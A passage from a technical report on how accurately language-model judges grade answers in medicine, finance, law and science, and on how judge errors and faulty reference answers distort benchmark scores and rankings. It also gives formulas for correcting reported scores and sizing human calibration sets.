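A second clinician marked only ten of the 500 answers and agreed on nine. With so few, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. A generous rater also makes every judge look strict, and the data can't show whether the rater was generous or the judges were strict. For the laryngoscopy question, the physician accepted a long reply that involved an otoscope, an instrument for looking into ears, reasoning that it covered the essential means indirectly. A judge that rejected this reply would have been marked wrong, even though the rejection was defensible.

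The specialist in neurovascular medicine also had to mark questions from other fields. A few wrong labels can't explain why GPT-5.1 rejected two thirds of the accepted answers, but a consistently lenient standard might explain much of it. If a second physician had marked even 100 of the answers, that would have helped settle this.

### What the health care reviews found

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies. Agreement between model judges and experts was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for partly structured tasks, and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges mix several measures of agreement, so the order of the tasks is more reliable than the numbers.

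Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, covered 134 studies and kept the measures apart. Raw agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in 10 studies, and correlations between scores from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13. These are some of the raw agreement rates:

| What the judge assessed | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
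| Multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines | 0.96 |
| Adequacy and safety of lung cancer advice | 0.90 |
| Single facts in summaries of hospital stays | 0.89 |
| Mental health counselling | 0.73 |
| Match between a medical term and a database entry | 0.66 |

Judges mostly did better when the criteria were concrete. The last row is an exception, since matching a term to an entry seems like a concrete task. The judge (GPT-5.2) had to decide whether the entry was correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated, and these fine distinctions make specialist answers hard to match. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 when it checked subtly altered ones.

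These medians may make the judges look better than they are, because only a small minority of the 134 studies reported comparable figures. The smaller review found that 13 of its 49 studies used no human experts, and that the others used a median of three. Of the 49 studies, 36 did not test for bias, and 27 used only judges from OpenAI's GPT family. Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn that a GPT judge may accept medical errors in GPT answers because both models have the same gaps in their knowledge.

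### When physicians disagree

The human standard used to evaluate a judge can change the result as much as the choice of judge. Li, Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Under the first measure, the judge gets credit for agreeing with any expert, even one whom all the others contradict.

HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians, is the best-known check of a model judge against physicians. Physicians wrote criteria for each medical conversation, and GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets each one. Li, Akhtar and colleagues report agreement between models and physicians of 0.57 to 0.71 on a version of F1 with a maximum of 1. Physicians agreed with each other about as much, at 0.57 to 0.73. Agreement was also similar in MedHELM, a set of medical benchmarks that used a different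 measure, at 0.47 between a panel of model judges and clinicians and 0.43 among the clinicians.

On these tasks, a judge agrees with a physician about as well as a second physician does, but this doesn't establish that the judge is as reliable as a physician. If physicians agree with each other at 0.65, a judge at 0.65 might be as reliable as they are, or it might make mistakes on clear cases and match them by chance on borderline ones. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing the judge's verdicts with ones that several physicians have settled together.

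The HealthBench figure is also in some doubt. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the GPT-4.1 grader an F1 of 0.79, which is outside the review's range. The original paper's calculation is worth checking before relying on the figure.

### The same verdict for different reasons

DeLucia and colleagues tested whether three model judges, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3-70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, notice when medical advice leaves out something important. They used 1,281 conversations from HealthBench and 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had recorded every omission in the 540 answers and how harmful it was.

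The judges could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones. The chance that a judge ranked a random pair correctly was between 49% and 66%, where guessing gives 50%. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all answers, which is no better than picking them at random. Giving the judge examples made it call more answers incomplete but didn't help it identify the ones that were.

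Judges often reached the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same omission in only 24.6% of cases. The omissions they named partly overlapped in 45.2% of cases and were entirely different in 30.2%. In one case, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Revising the answer to address the judge's criticism would have left out the clinician's warning.

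The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges, compared the reasons. The HealthBench labels also came from a model, GPT-4.1, which applied the physicians' criteria. The clinicians' own labels on the 540 answers are stronger evidence, and the judges did worse against those labels, at 49% to 56%.

These judges mostly had no list of what a complete answer should contain. In answer matching, the reference serves as that list. When the judges received the physicians' checklist for HealthBench, their rankings were right 85% to 93% of the time. This result is partly circular because GPT-4.1 had produced the labels from the same checklist. Still, it suggests that models apply a given list much more consistently than they write one.

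A judge may also be good at one criterion and bad at another. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. For the paper's own benchmark, six physicians scored AI-written second opinions on 110 cases. The team then tuned the judge's instructions separately for each criterion on 80 of the cases and used the other 30 to check the result.

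### Dietitians and psychologists

Much of the later work cites an early warning in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024). Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of answers to 25 requests in their field, and GPT-4 compared the same pairs without a reference.

| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
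| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 in the role of an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |

A coin flip between two answers would agree half the time, so GPT-4 was only slightly better than chance. This was also true of the experts, though to a lesser degree. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert added four percentage points in each field, or one request in 25.

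The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. Experts rejected answers with outdated or harmful advice, such as one that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed these problems and repeated details from the answers. It also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts worried that too much detail would overwhelm a client.

Mental health is still a difficult field for GPT-4's successors. In the review by Li, Li and colleagues, GPT-4o's scores for the safety of counselling replies had a correlation of only 0.48 with experts' scores, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.94 on one part of a psychosocial safety scale. Because results vary this much, an evaluator can't assume that a new judge is reliable in this field without testing it on the criteria in question.

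### Finance

Financial questions more often have one right answer, which makes the value of a reference easier to measure. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with full worked answers, which took about an hour per question. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, collected 1,200 answers from six models, and had three people mark each answer. They dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict, so the results leave out the hardest cases.

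Every judge agreed better with the experts when it had a reference answer written by an expert. With such a reference, Qwen 2.5 7B could agree with the experts better than the much larger GPT-4o did without one. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference in pairwise judging, its kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on the questions it had answered wrongly.

The source of the reference matters less than whether someone has checked it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had verified, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong reference. Unchecked references are risky, since Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 model-written references that came with the MT-Bench questions had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

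A good reference answer can still be too narrow. For a question about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts, the reference answer is an expense of $7,875 in the first nine months, calculated by spreading the payments evenly. The accounting standard permits this simplified treatment for low-value items but doesn't require it. A reply that put the lease on the balance sheet would look very different but might be defensible, which an accountant would recognize and a judge that compared the totals would miss.

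Vague criteria are also a problem in judging longer financial documents. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents for company finance, GPT-5.2 and a Claude Opus model scored the same business briefs. The correlations between their rankings for clarity, recency and relevance ranged from −0.03 to 0.29, partly because the Opus model gave nearly every brief a similar score. The two models also differed in how strictly they marked accuracy, but this didn't change the main result. Adjusting for it would raise the weakest system's accuracy to about 0.45, far below the best system's 0.77.

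### Law and science

Legal answers are easy or hard to judge for much the same reasons as answers in other specialist fields. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested models on statute questions that had official answers. The judge agreed with human markers on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It accepted 85% of the correct answers and rejected 97% of the wrong ones. Some of the correct answers it rejected were less specific than the reference. The two human markers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88 without special legal training, because they had the official answer and the relevant law in front of them.

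*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that three examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points. The examiner who gave 1 point did so because the essay never cited the decisive section of the law. Another thought the section was implicit. Three model judges gave 5.5, 5.5 and 6. These scores are near the average of the human scores but do not settle the examiners' dispute, even though their close agreement makes them look reliable. This is a single example, and it may be in the paper because it is striking.

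Other legal results conflict. On a Polish exam for members of a public appeals body, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that a model's marks diverged substantially from the human committee's. *BriefMe* (2025), a test of help with legal briefs, was more favourable to the model judge. One of its authors, who had a relevant background, reviewed ratings of completed legal arguments and scored the judge's ratings 4.9 and the human experts' ratings 3.1 to 4.3. A single reviewer is thin evidence, but the result is a reminder that experts can be careless raters.

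In science, too, the task matters more than the subject. *LeMat-Synth* (2025) had judges score how well models extracted recipes for making materials from research papers. Experts had annotated 80 of the recipes. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an agreement with the experts of only 0.28, where 1 is perfect, and the next best had 0.17. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) compared judges with 11 doctoral students in computer science on summaries of research. Serious errors were rare, at under 10%, but in 24.2% of cases the judge didn't label a reference as essential when the students had. Judging medical omissions is similarly difficult, since both tasks require knowing what a good answer must include.

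### Which verdicts need an expert

Expert time is most useful before grading starts. An expert can write or check the reference answer, list other acceptable answers, identify what a reply must contain, and note the country and guideline the reference is based on. This work improves the verdicts on every model that later answers the question. It may take less expert time if a model drafts the reference and an expert verifies it.

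With such a reference, people outside the field can settle many of the remaining cases.

| Candidate answer | Who should settle it |
|---|---|
| Gives a name, number or section of law that the reference also gives | Model judge, with a non-expert checking a sample |
| Leaves out part of the reference | Non-expert if the reference marks the essential parts, otherwise an expert |
| Recommends a different drug, legal basis or accounting method | Expert, unless it is on the list of alternatives |
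| Gives advice or reasoning for which there is no reference | At least two experts |

Li, Akhtar and colleagues sort uses of a judge into three levels of risk. Research carries the lowest risk, so some wrong verdicts are acceptable in a benchmark if the evaluator measures them. At the middle level, which includes checking summaries of patient records, a person must verify the output before any clinical use. The highest level covers judges whose verdicts may directly affect care, for example through medication alerts. For these, the researchers call for experts from several institutions and continuous monitoring. For high-risk uses in finance, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends tuning the judge to examples that people have rated and having specialists check it periodically.

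An expert can save time by reviewing only some of the verdicts if the judge's errors are concentrated there. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge rejected 38% of the answers, and those rejections contained 92% of its mistakes, so an expert could correct most of them by reviewing only the rejections. In the French medical test, GPT-5.1's rejections contained 87% of its mistakes but also made up 87% of the answers, so reviewing only the rejections would save little time.

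Li, Li and colleagues suggest sending experts the cases on which the judge is uncertain. The near-random scores for incomplete medical advice show that this can fail, so an evaluator should first test this method on answers that experts have already marked. Experts should also check a random sample of the answers the judge accepts, even when most of its errors are wrong rejections, because otherwise no expert will see the dangerous answers it accepts.

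## How judge errors change benchmark scores and rankings

A benchmark score is the share of answers that the judge accepts, which includes some wrong answers and leaves out some correct ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the equation that links this score to the true one. If θ is the share of answers that are truly correct, then on average

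reported score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the share of answers that are correct and accepted by the judge, and the second is the share that are wrong but accepted. In their example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so a generator that is right half the time scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

| True score | Reported score | Error in points |
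|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | +30 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

The error in the benchmark score changes sign when 75% of the answers are correct. The judge then wrongly accepts 30% of the incorrect quarter and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct three quarters. Each comes to 7.5% of all answers, so they cancel out.

This judge's scores can only range from 30% to 90%, so differences between models shrink. The equation multiplies every gap by Youden's J, which is 0.6 here, so a true gap of 10 points becomes 6. Smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from chance. If two models with true scores of 50% and 60% each answer their own random sample of questions, an evaluator needs about 2.6 times as many questions to tell them apart with this judge as with a perfect one.

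Specificity matters most on hard benchmarks, where most answers are wrong. Even a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 nearly doubles a true accuracy of 5%, to 9.5%. Sensitivity matters most on easy benchmarks, where the same judge lowers a true accuracy of 95% to 90.5%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues warn that some published improvements may come from judge errors. For example, two models that are both right half the time will appear 10 points apart if one team scores the first with a perfect judge and another team scores the second with the judge in the table.

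### When models change places

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model it grades, and its J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is above zero, its errors distort the scores but keep the models in the right order on average, because a higher true score still produces a higher reported one.

A judge can reverse the ranking of two models if its error rates differ between them. Suppose model A answers 60% of the questions correctly and model B 55%. The judge accepts 80% of A's correct answers and 5% of its wrong ones (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95), but 95% of B's correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones (sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.90). A then scores 50% and B about 57%.

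- Model A: 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 50%
- Model B: 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.10 ≈ 57%

Model B scores 7 points higher, although A is better by 5. When two models are closer in accuracy, a much smaller difference in the judge's error rates can change the ranking. Suppose the true accuracies are 62% and 60%, and the judge's specificity is 0.95 for both models. If the judge accepts 90% of the better model's correct answers and 93% of the other's, the better model's lead disappears. Few evaluators check enough answers per model to notice a three-point difference in sensitivity.

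### Five judges, five medical scores

In the French medical test, the physician accepted 150 of the 500 answers, so the true score was 30%. Belmadani and colleagues don't report the score each judge would have given, but it can be calculated from their precision and recall figures. For example, GPT-5.1 accepted 32% of the 150 correct answers, or 48. These made up 76% of its acceptances, so it accepted 63 answers in total, for a score of 12.6%.

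The table gives the share of answers that each marker accepted. Each generator wrote 100 answers.

| Generator | Physician | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen-80B | MedGemma-27B | Phi-3.5-mini, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 37% | 22% | 33% | 38% | 65% | 94% |
| Gemma | 35% | 10% | 26% | 29% | 48% | 99% |
| MedGemma-4B | 34% | 12% | 24% | 30% | 48% | 98% |
| Llama, medically trained | 29% | 9% | 7% | 20% | 26% | 68% |
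| Qwen, medically trained | 15% | 10% | 11% | 13% | 20% | 50% |
| All 500 answers | 30% | 12.6% | 20.2% | 26% | 41.4% | 81.8% |

GPT-5.1 and Qwen-80B are almost equally accurate as judges, at 77% and 78%, but the score from GPT-5.1 is less than half the score from Qwen-80B. This can happen because accuracy treats all mistakes the same, while wrong rejections lower the score and wrong acceptances raise it. Of GPT-5.1's 117 mistakes, 102 were wrong rejections and 15 were wrong acceptances. Qwen-80B made 112 mistakes, with 66 wrong rejections and 46 wrong acceptances, so most of them cancelled out.

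Judge errors can also change the order of models. The physician scored the medically trained Llama 14 points above the medically trained Qwen, while Gemini scored it 4 points below and GPT-5.1 scored it 1 point below. Gemini accepted seven correct answers from each model, which was a quarter of Llama's correct answers but almost half of Qwen's. It also accepted four of Qwen's wrong answers. A 4-point lead on 100 questions could easily be chance, but the loss of a 14-point lead is hard to explain that way. Two other judges, Qwen-80B and MedGemma-27B, kept the two models in the physician's order.

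Even if the physician was too generous and the true score is below 30%, the judges' scores range from 12.6% to 81.8% for the same answers.

### High agreement and different scores

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran an early test of how judges' errors affect scores. They had 11 language models and two string-matching programs mark the answers that nine models gave to 400 TriviaQA questions, with the reference answers provided. Human markers agreed with each other almost perfectly (Scott's pi of 0.96), so disagreement about the rules can't explain much of the judges' error.

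The best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, had a Scott's pi of 0.87 to 0.88, but the scores they gave were still up to 5 points away from the human scores. Thakur and colleagues also report that judges with over 90% raw agreement could be more than 10 points off. This can't happen on a single set of answers, because the judge and the humans would disagree on fewer than 10% of them. The agreement figures were presumably averages over several generators, and the large errors occurred on some of them. Raw agreement only limits how large the error in a score can be. A judge that agrees with people on 80% of a generator's answers could report exactly the right score or be 20 points off.

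They also summarise each judge with two numbers. The judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c, and otherwise answers "correct" with probability P₊ regardless of the answer. Under this model, the earlier equation becomes

reported score = P_c × θ + (1 − P_c) × P₊.

P_c is Youden's J, and P₊ is the true score at which the judge's errors cancel out. The errors move every other score towards P₊, and move it further when J is low. The last three columns below show the equation's results for three of the judges.

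| Judge | P_c | P₊ | True 50% | True 70% | True 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 52% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 67% | 80% | 93% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 40% | 54% | 67% |

Llama-2 70B and JudgeLM have similar pi values (0.69 and 0.65), but their scores for a generator with a true score of 70% would differ by 26 points. Most of the judges were lenient when they erred, with a P₊ well above 0.5.

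Some weak judges still ranked the generators well. Mistral 7B and a program that only checked whether the reply contained a reference answer had a pi of about 0.65, but their rankings correlated at 0.98 and 0.99 with the human ranking. Their errors must have been similar enough across generators to preserve the order. The nine generators were also fairly easy to rank because they differed widely in ability, from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo. Models that are a point or two apart on a current leaderboard are much easier to misorder.

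Thakur and colleagues also found one reason why a judge's errors can differ between generators. They labelled the mistakes in 900 answers by a small Llama model. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named something wrong, such as the wrong monarch, but only 34% of those that were too vague. Suppose two generators each answer 60% of questions correctly. This judge would add less than 1 point to the score of a generator whose wrong answers all name something wrong, but almost 14 points if half of them were too vague instead.

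### What happens when evaluators change the judge

More recent studies have marked the same answers with different judges. The largest differences appear in *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), which had 11 models grade one another's conversations. The judges' average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.72, so the choice of judge changed a score about as much as the choice of model. Every model also favoured itself, by an average of only 2.6 points, but the weakest model gained 12.9, enough to lift it past better models if each model marks its own work.

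Other studies found smaller effects. *OmniVChat* (2026) had six judges from the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3 families mark one set of replies by Gemini 3.7 Flash. Any two judges agreed on 88% to 96% of the verdicts, and their overall scores ranged only from 0.643 to 0.678, so many of the disagreements must have cancelled out. They cancelled less within individual categories, where the scores differed by up to 8 points. Because the judges marked only one model's replies, this test can't show whether they would have ranked models differently.

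*Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes benchmarks graded by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Up to one verdict in six changed when the same judge ran again, but this explained almost none of the variation in scores, while the choice of judge explained 11% to 24%. Random changes tend to cancel out over many answers, but consistent leniency does not. Switching judges changed the models' scores but not their order, so any fixed pass mark would need to be reset. In a separate test on code changes, a judge without a reference also kept the models in order, but it scored them all between 90% and 100%, which made them hard to tell apart.

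In three studies, the choice of judge had little effect on scores or rankings. *BrokenMath* (2025), a test of whether models try to prove false theorems, reports basically identical scores with GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast as judges. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, the choice of judge explained 0.2% of the variation in scores, and the cheapest judges changed the score of an average answer by only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the detailed marking criteria made no measurable difference as long as the judges still had the official answer. Chandak and colleagues found no significant rank changes when they switched between judges that had the reference answer.

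Pairwise comparisons give the judge more discretion. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports that using a different judge can reorder the systems. It also compared three cheap judges with users' votes on 2,351 pairs of answers. All three disagreed with the user on 15.8% of the pairs, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. This may be partly because each pair had only one vote, and that user could have preferred the worse answer. When the votes were combined into 23 comparisons between systems, all three judges reached the same wrong conclusion in only one.

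The clearest change in rank came from replacing the program that graded PHYBench, a set of physics problems. The program scored how similar two formulas looked, and gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) when the reference was √6P/18, although the two are equal. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a model judge that had the reference, and removed 13 of the 100 questions because experts found them faulty.

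| Generator | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

Gemini's 20-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol became a tie. These figures imply that the program had accepted about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers but up to 60% of Gemini's. Both models could do the physics, and the original score mostly measured how closely their formulas resembled the reference.

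### Wording, number formats and a false language gap

In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on either English documents or their Spanish translations, so the models should have learned the same facts. Standard multiple-choice scoring still put them more than 2 points apart. The gap fell below 1 point when each option had several paraphrases and only the most favourable one counted. For free-text answers, adding paraphrased references removed the gap on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and reduced it on TriviaQA. The comparison assumes that the translation kept all the facts, but the gap on Natural Questions can't have been mainly about knowledge, because it disappeared when only the references changed.

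MGSM, a widely used test of mathematics in different languages, had a larger problem. It consists of 250 school problems in English, with professional translations into ten languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) first found what looked like a clear weakness outside English. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but 80.0% in French, which is not a low-resource language.

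Part of the gap came from errors in extracting the answers. The original program parsed the French "2.000" (two thousand) as 2 and couldn't match Bengali digits with the reference. The rest came from flaws in the questions. In one, the English version says that every second glass costs 60% of the full price, but the German version says that every additional glass does, so the reference answer is right only for the English version.

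Peter and colleagues corrected both problems and measured their effects separately.

| Questions | Answer extraction | GPT-5, English | GPT-5, French | Gemma 3 27B, English | Gemma 3 27B, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 97.6% | 80.0% | 98.4% | 45.2% |
| Original | Improved | 97.6% | 90.0% | 98.4% | 86.4% |
| Corrected | Original | 99.6% | 88.0% | 100.0% | 44.0% |
| Corrected | Improved | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 91.2% |

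GPT-5's gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2 points, which is three questions. The two corrections contributed about equally. Gemma's Bengali score rose mainly because the new program could read the digits in its answers.

The corrections didn't remove every language gap. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, scored 22 points lower in Swahili than in English before them and 18 points lower afterwards. Strong models now get almost every MGSM question right, so the test can't show whether they have a gap on harder problems. The team mostly looked for faults in questions that strong models failed, so it was more likely to find errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them.

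MGSM used no model judge. A good judge could have read "2.000" correctly, but it would not have fixed the German question, because an answer-matching judge has to treat the reference answer as correct.

### When the reference answer is wrong

A judge that perfectly matches answers to references still repeats every error in the references. If 10% of the references are wrong and a generator never gives the same wrong answers, it can score at most 90%. A generator that repeats some of these errors, perhaps because it saw the published answers in training, can outscore a better one. For example, a generator that correctly answers 98% of the questions with correct references and matches none of the wrong references scores 88.2%. Another that correctly answers only 95% of those questions but matches 30% of the wrong references scores 88.5%.

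Several audits have found many faults in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong, according to the title of its report. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions, using repeated attempts by strong models as additional evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689.

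A revision could involve the question, the reference answer or the worked explanation, so the reference was not necessarily wrong in all 1,143 revised questions. Some of the 689 unsettled questions may also be sound, since the team left a question unsettled when it lacked the expertise to decide. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or reference was wrong.

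Ansari and colleagues separated faulty questions and references from faulty marking. Physicists reviewed problems from six benchmarks and found the cause of 308 apparent model errors:

| Cause | Six benchmarks | Physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference | 194 | 86 |
| Faulty marking | 95 | 4 |
| Real model error | 19 | 8 |

Of the 95 marking errors, 88 came from two benchmarks that used rule-based programs for marking. On Humanity's Last Exam, which uses a model judge that sees the reference answer, faulty materials caused more than 20 times as many false failures as the judge did, so a better judge would have made almost no difference there.

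The corrected scores need more caution because the researchers audited only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. They removed 86 of the original 202 physics questions, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing 86 failed questions would raise a score of 47.3% to about 82% with no change in the model's answers. Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but nobody checked for faults in the questions that the model appeared to get right. The selection may also favour GPT-5.6 Sol over the other models, since its own failures determined which questions the experts reviewed.

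The result on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the physics of materials, is stronger evidence. Experts reviewed every question, repaired 29 and removed only one, and the same judge marked the answers before and after. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Repairs can make a question easier by adding information, but sometimes that information is necessary. In CritPt, another of the six benchmarks, one question asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without stating which of two conventions to use. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a judge whose reference answer used one convention would reject a correct answer that used the other.

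### Errors near the top of the scale

Wrong references matter most for the best models because those models make few mistakes of their own. The table assumes that 10% of references are wrong, that the wrong references are spread evenly over the questions, and that no generator's answer matches a wrong reference.

| True score | Reported score | Reported failures | Failures caused by wrong references |
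|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 13% of them |
| 80% | 72.0% | 28.0% | 29% of them |
| 98% | 88.2% | 11.8% | 83% of them |

An evaluator who reads the answers marked wrong will mostly find real mistakes for the weakest model but correct answers for the strongest. The strongest model's score also seems to leave nearly 12 points for improvement when only 2 remain.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, contributed by experts who supplied their own solutions. To avoid errors by a model judge, the team asked for numbers instead of formulas wherever possible. For example, they added specific values to a question about how quickly hypothetical particles called axions turn into light, so that a program could check the numerical answer.

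Some of the references were still wrong. The team initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time, and its final score was 49 out of 50. When a model truly fails one question in 50, a single wrong reference doubles its apparent failure rate. The later check also found two questions that didn't fully specify their conventions, so the team changed the marking key to accept the alternatives it had seen.

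Errors of this size can also determine which model ranks first. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) found that neighbouring agents at the top of two leaderboards were statistically tied, and connected this to errors in the programs that check the agents' work. It also cites two 2026 analyses which argue that difficult answer keys become too expensive or impossible to write once models know more than the people writing them. Before then, evaluators can recheck the reference answers for questions that a strong model is marked as failing. If several strong models independently give the same "wrong" answer, evaluators should first check whether the reference is wrong.

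## Correcting and reporting scores given by a model judge

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can work back from the reported score to the true one. Epidemiologists solved the same problem decades ago. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for model judges. It rearranges the equation that links the true score to the reported one:

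corrected score = (reported score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The judge in this report's first worked example had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it accepted 66 of 100 answers. If every answer had been wrong, it would still have accepted about 30%. Subtracting those 30 points from 66% leaves 36%, and dividing by Youden's J, which is 0.6, gives the true score of 60%.

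An accurate correction requires accurate estimates of the two error rates. Evaluators get these from a *calibration set* of answers that both people and the judge have marked. If the set by chance gave a specificity of 0.75 instead of 0.70, the corrected score would be 63%. The formula divides by J, so the same error shifts the corrected score more when the judge is weak.

### How uncertain a corrected score is

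The judged answers are only a sample of what the generator could have written, and the calibration set is a sample too. Lee and colleagues combine both sources of uncertainty in one formula:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J².

Here p is the reported score, n is the number of answers used to compute it, θ is the corrected score, q₀ is the specificity, and q₁ is the sensitivity. The calibration set contains m₀ wrong answers and m₁ correct ones.

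Suppose the judge accepted 66% of 1,000 answers, and the calibration set has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. The sample of judged answers then contributes a quarter of the corrected score's variance, and uncertainty in specificity and sensitivity contributes a little under 40% each. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected score runs from about 50% to 70%. The usual interval for the uncorrected score is much narrower, from 63% to 69%, but misses the true score of 60%.

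Running the judge on more answers would hardly narrow the interval. Even an unlimited number would narrow it only to about 52% to 68%, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with the same judge, 1,000 judged answers and 200 human-marked ones. Their intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, whatever that score was. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except when the true score was near 75%, where this judge's two kinds of error cancel out.

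Their published code also adds one right and one wrong verdict to the counts used to estimate each error rate before calculating the interval. Otherwise, a judge that correctly rejected ten out of ten wrong answers would seem to have a specificity of exactly 1, with no uncertainty.

### How many answers people need to mark

The variance formula also shows how many correct and how many wrong answers people should mark. For judges with low error rates, Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the best division:

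m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)).

In the 66% example, the rule divides 200 answers almost evenly, into 94 wrong and 106 correct ones. If the same judge accepted only 40% of the answers on a harder benchmark, the rule would give 144 wrong and 56 correct answers. The rule requires estimates of the judge's error rates, which Lee and colleagues get from a small pilot of, for example, ten wrong and ten correct answers.

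Nobody knows which answers are wrong until people have marked them, so an evaluator can only approximate this division, for example by using answers that people marked earlier.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human-marked answers bring the width of the interval below 0.1, or ten percentage points. This is a special case because the judge accepts 30% of a very large set of answers, exactly the share it would accept if all were wrong. The corrected score is therefore 0, and the interval has only an upper half. Even then, the published code gives a width of about 0.13 for an even split of the human-marked answers and 0.11 for the recommended split. At a corrected score of 60%, the same judge would need about 560 human-marked answers to get below 0.1.

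The method extends to scores with several categories. For each mark an answer can deserve, the evaluator estimates how often the judge gives each possible mark. In a simulation with six marks, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", the judge gave too many middle marks. It gave 312 of 1,000 items a "weak accept" when only 250 deserved one, and the correction reduced the figure to 265. Each category needs its own human-marked examples, so rare categories may have to be merged.

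### When the correction makes things worse

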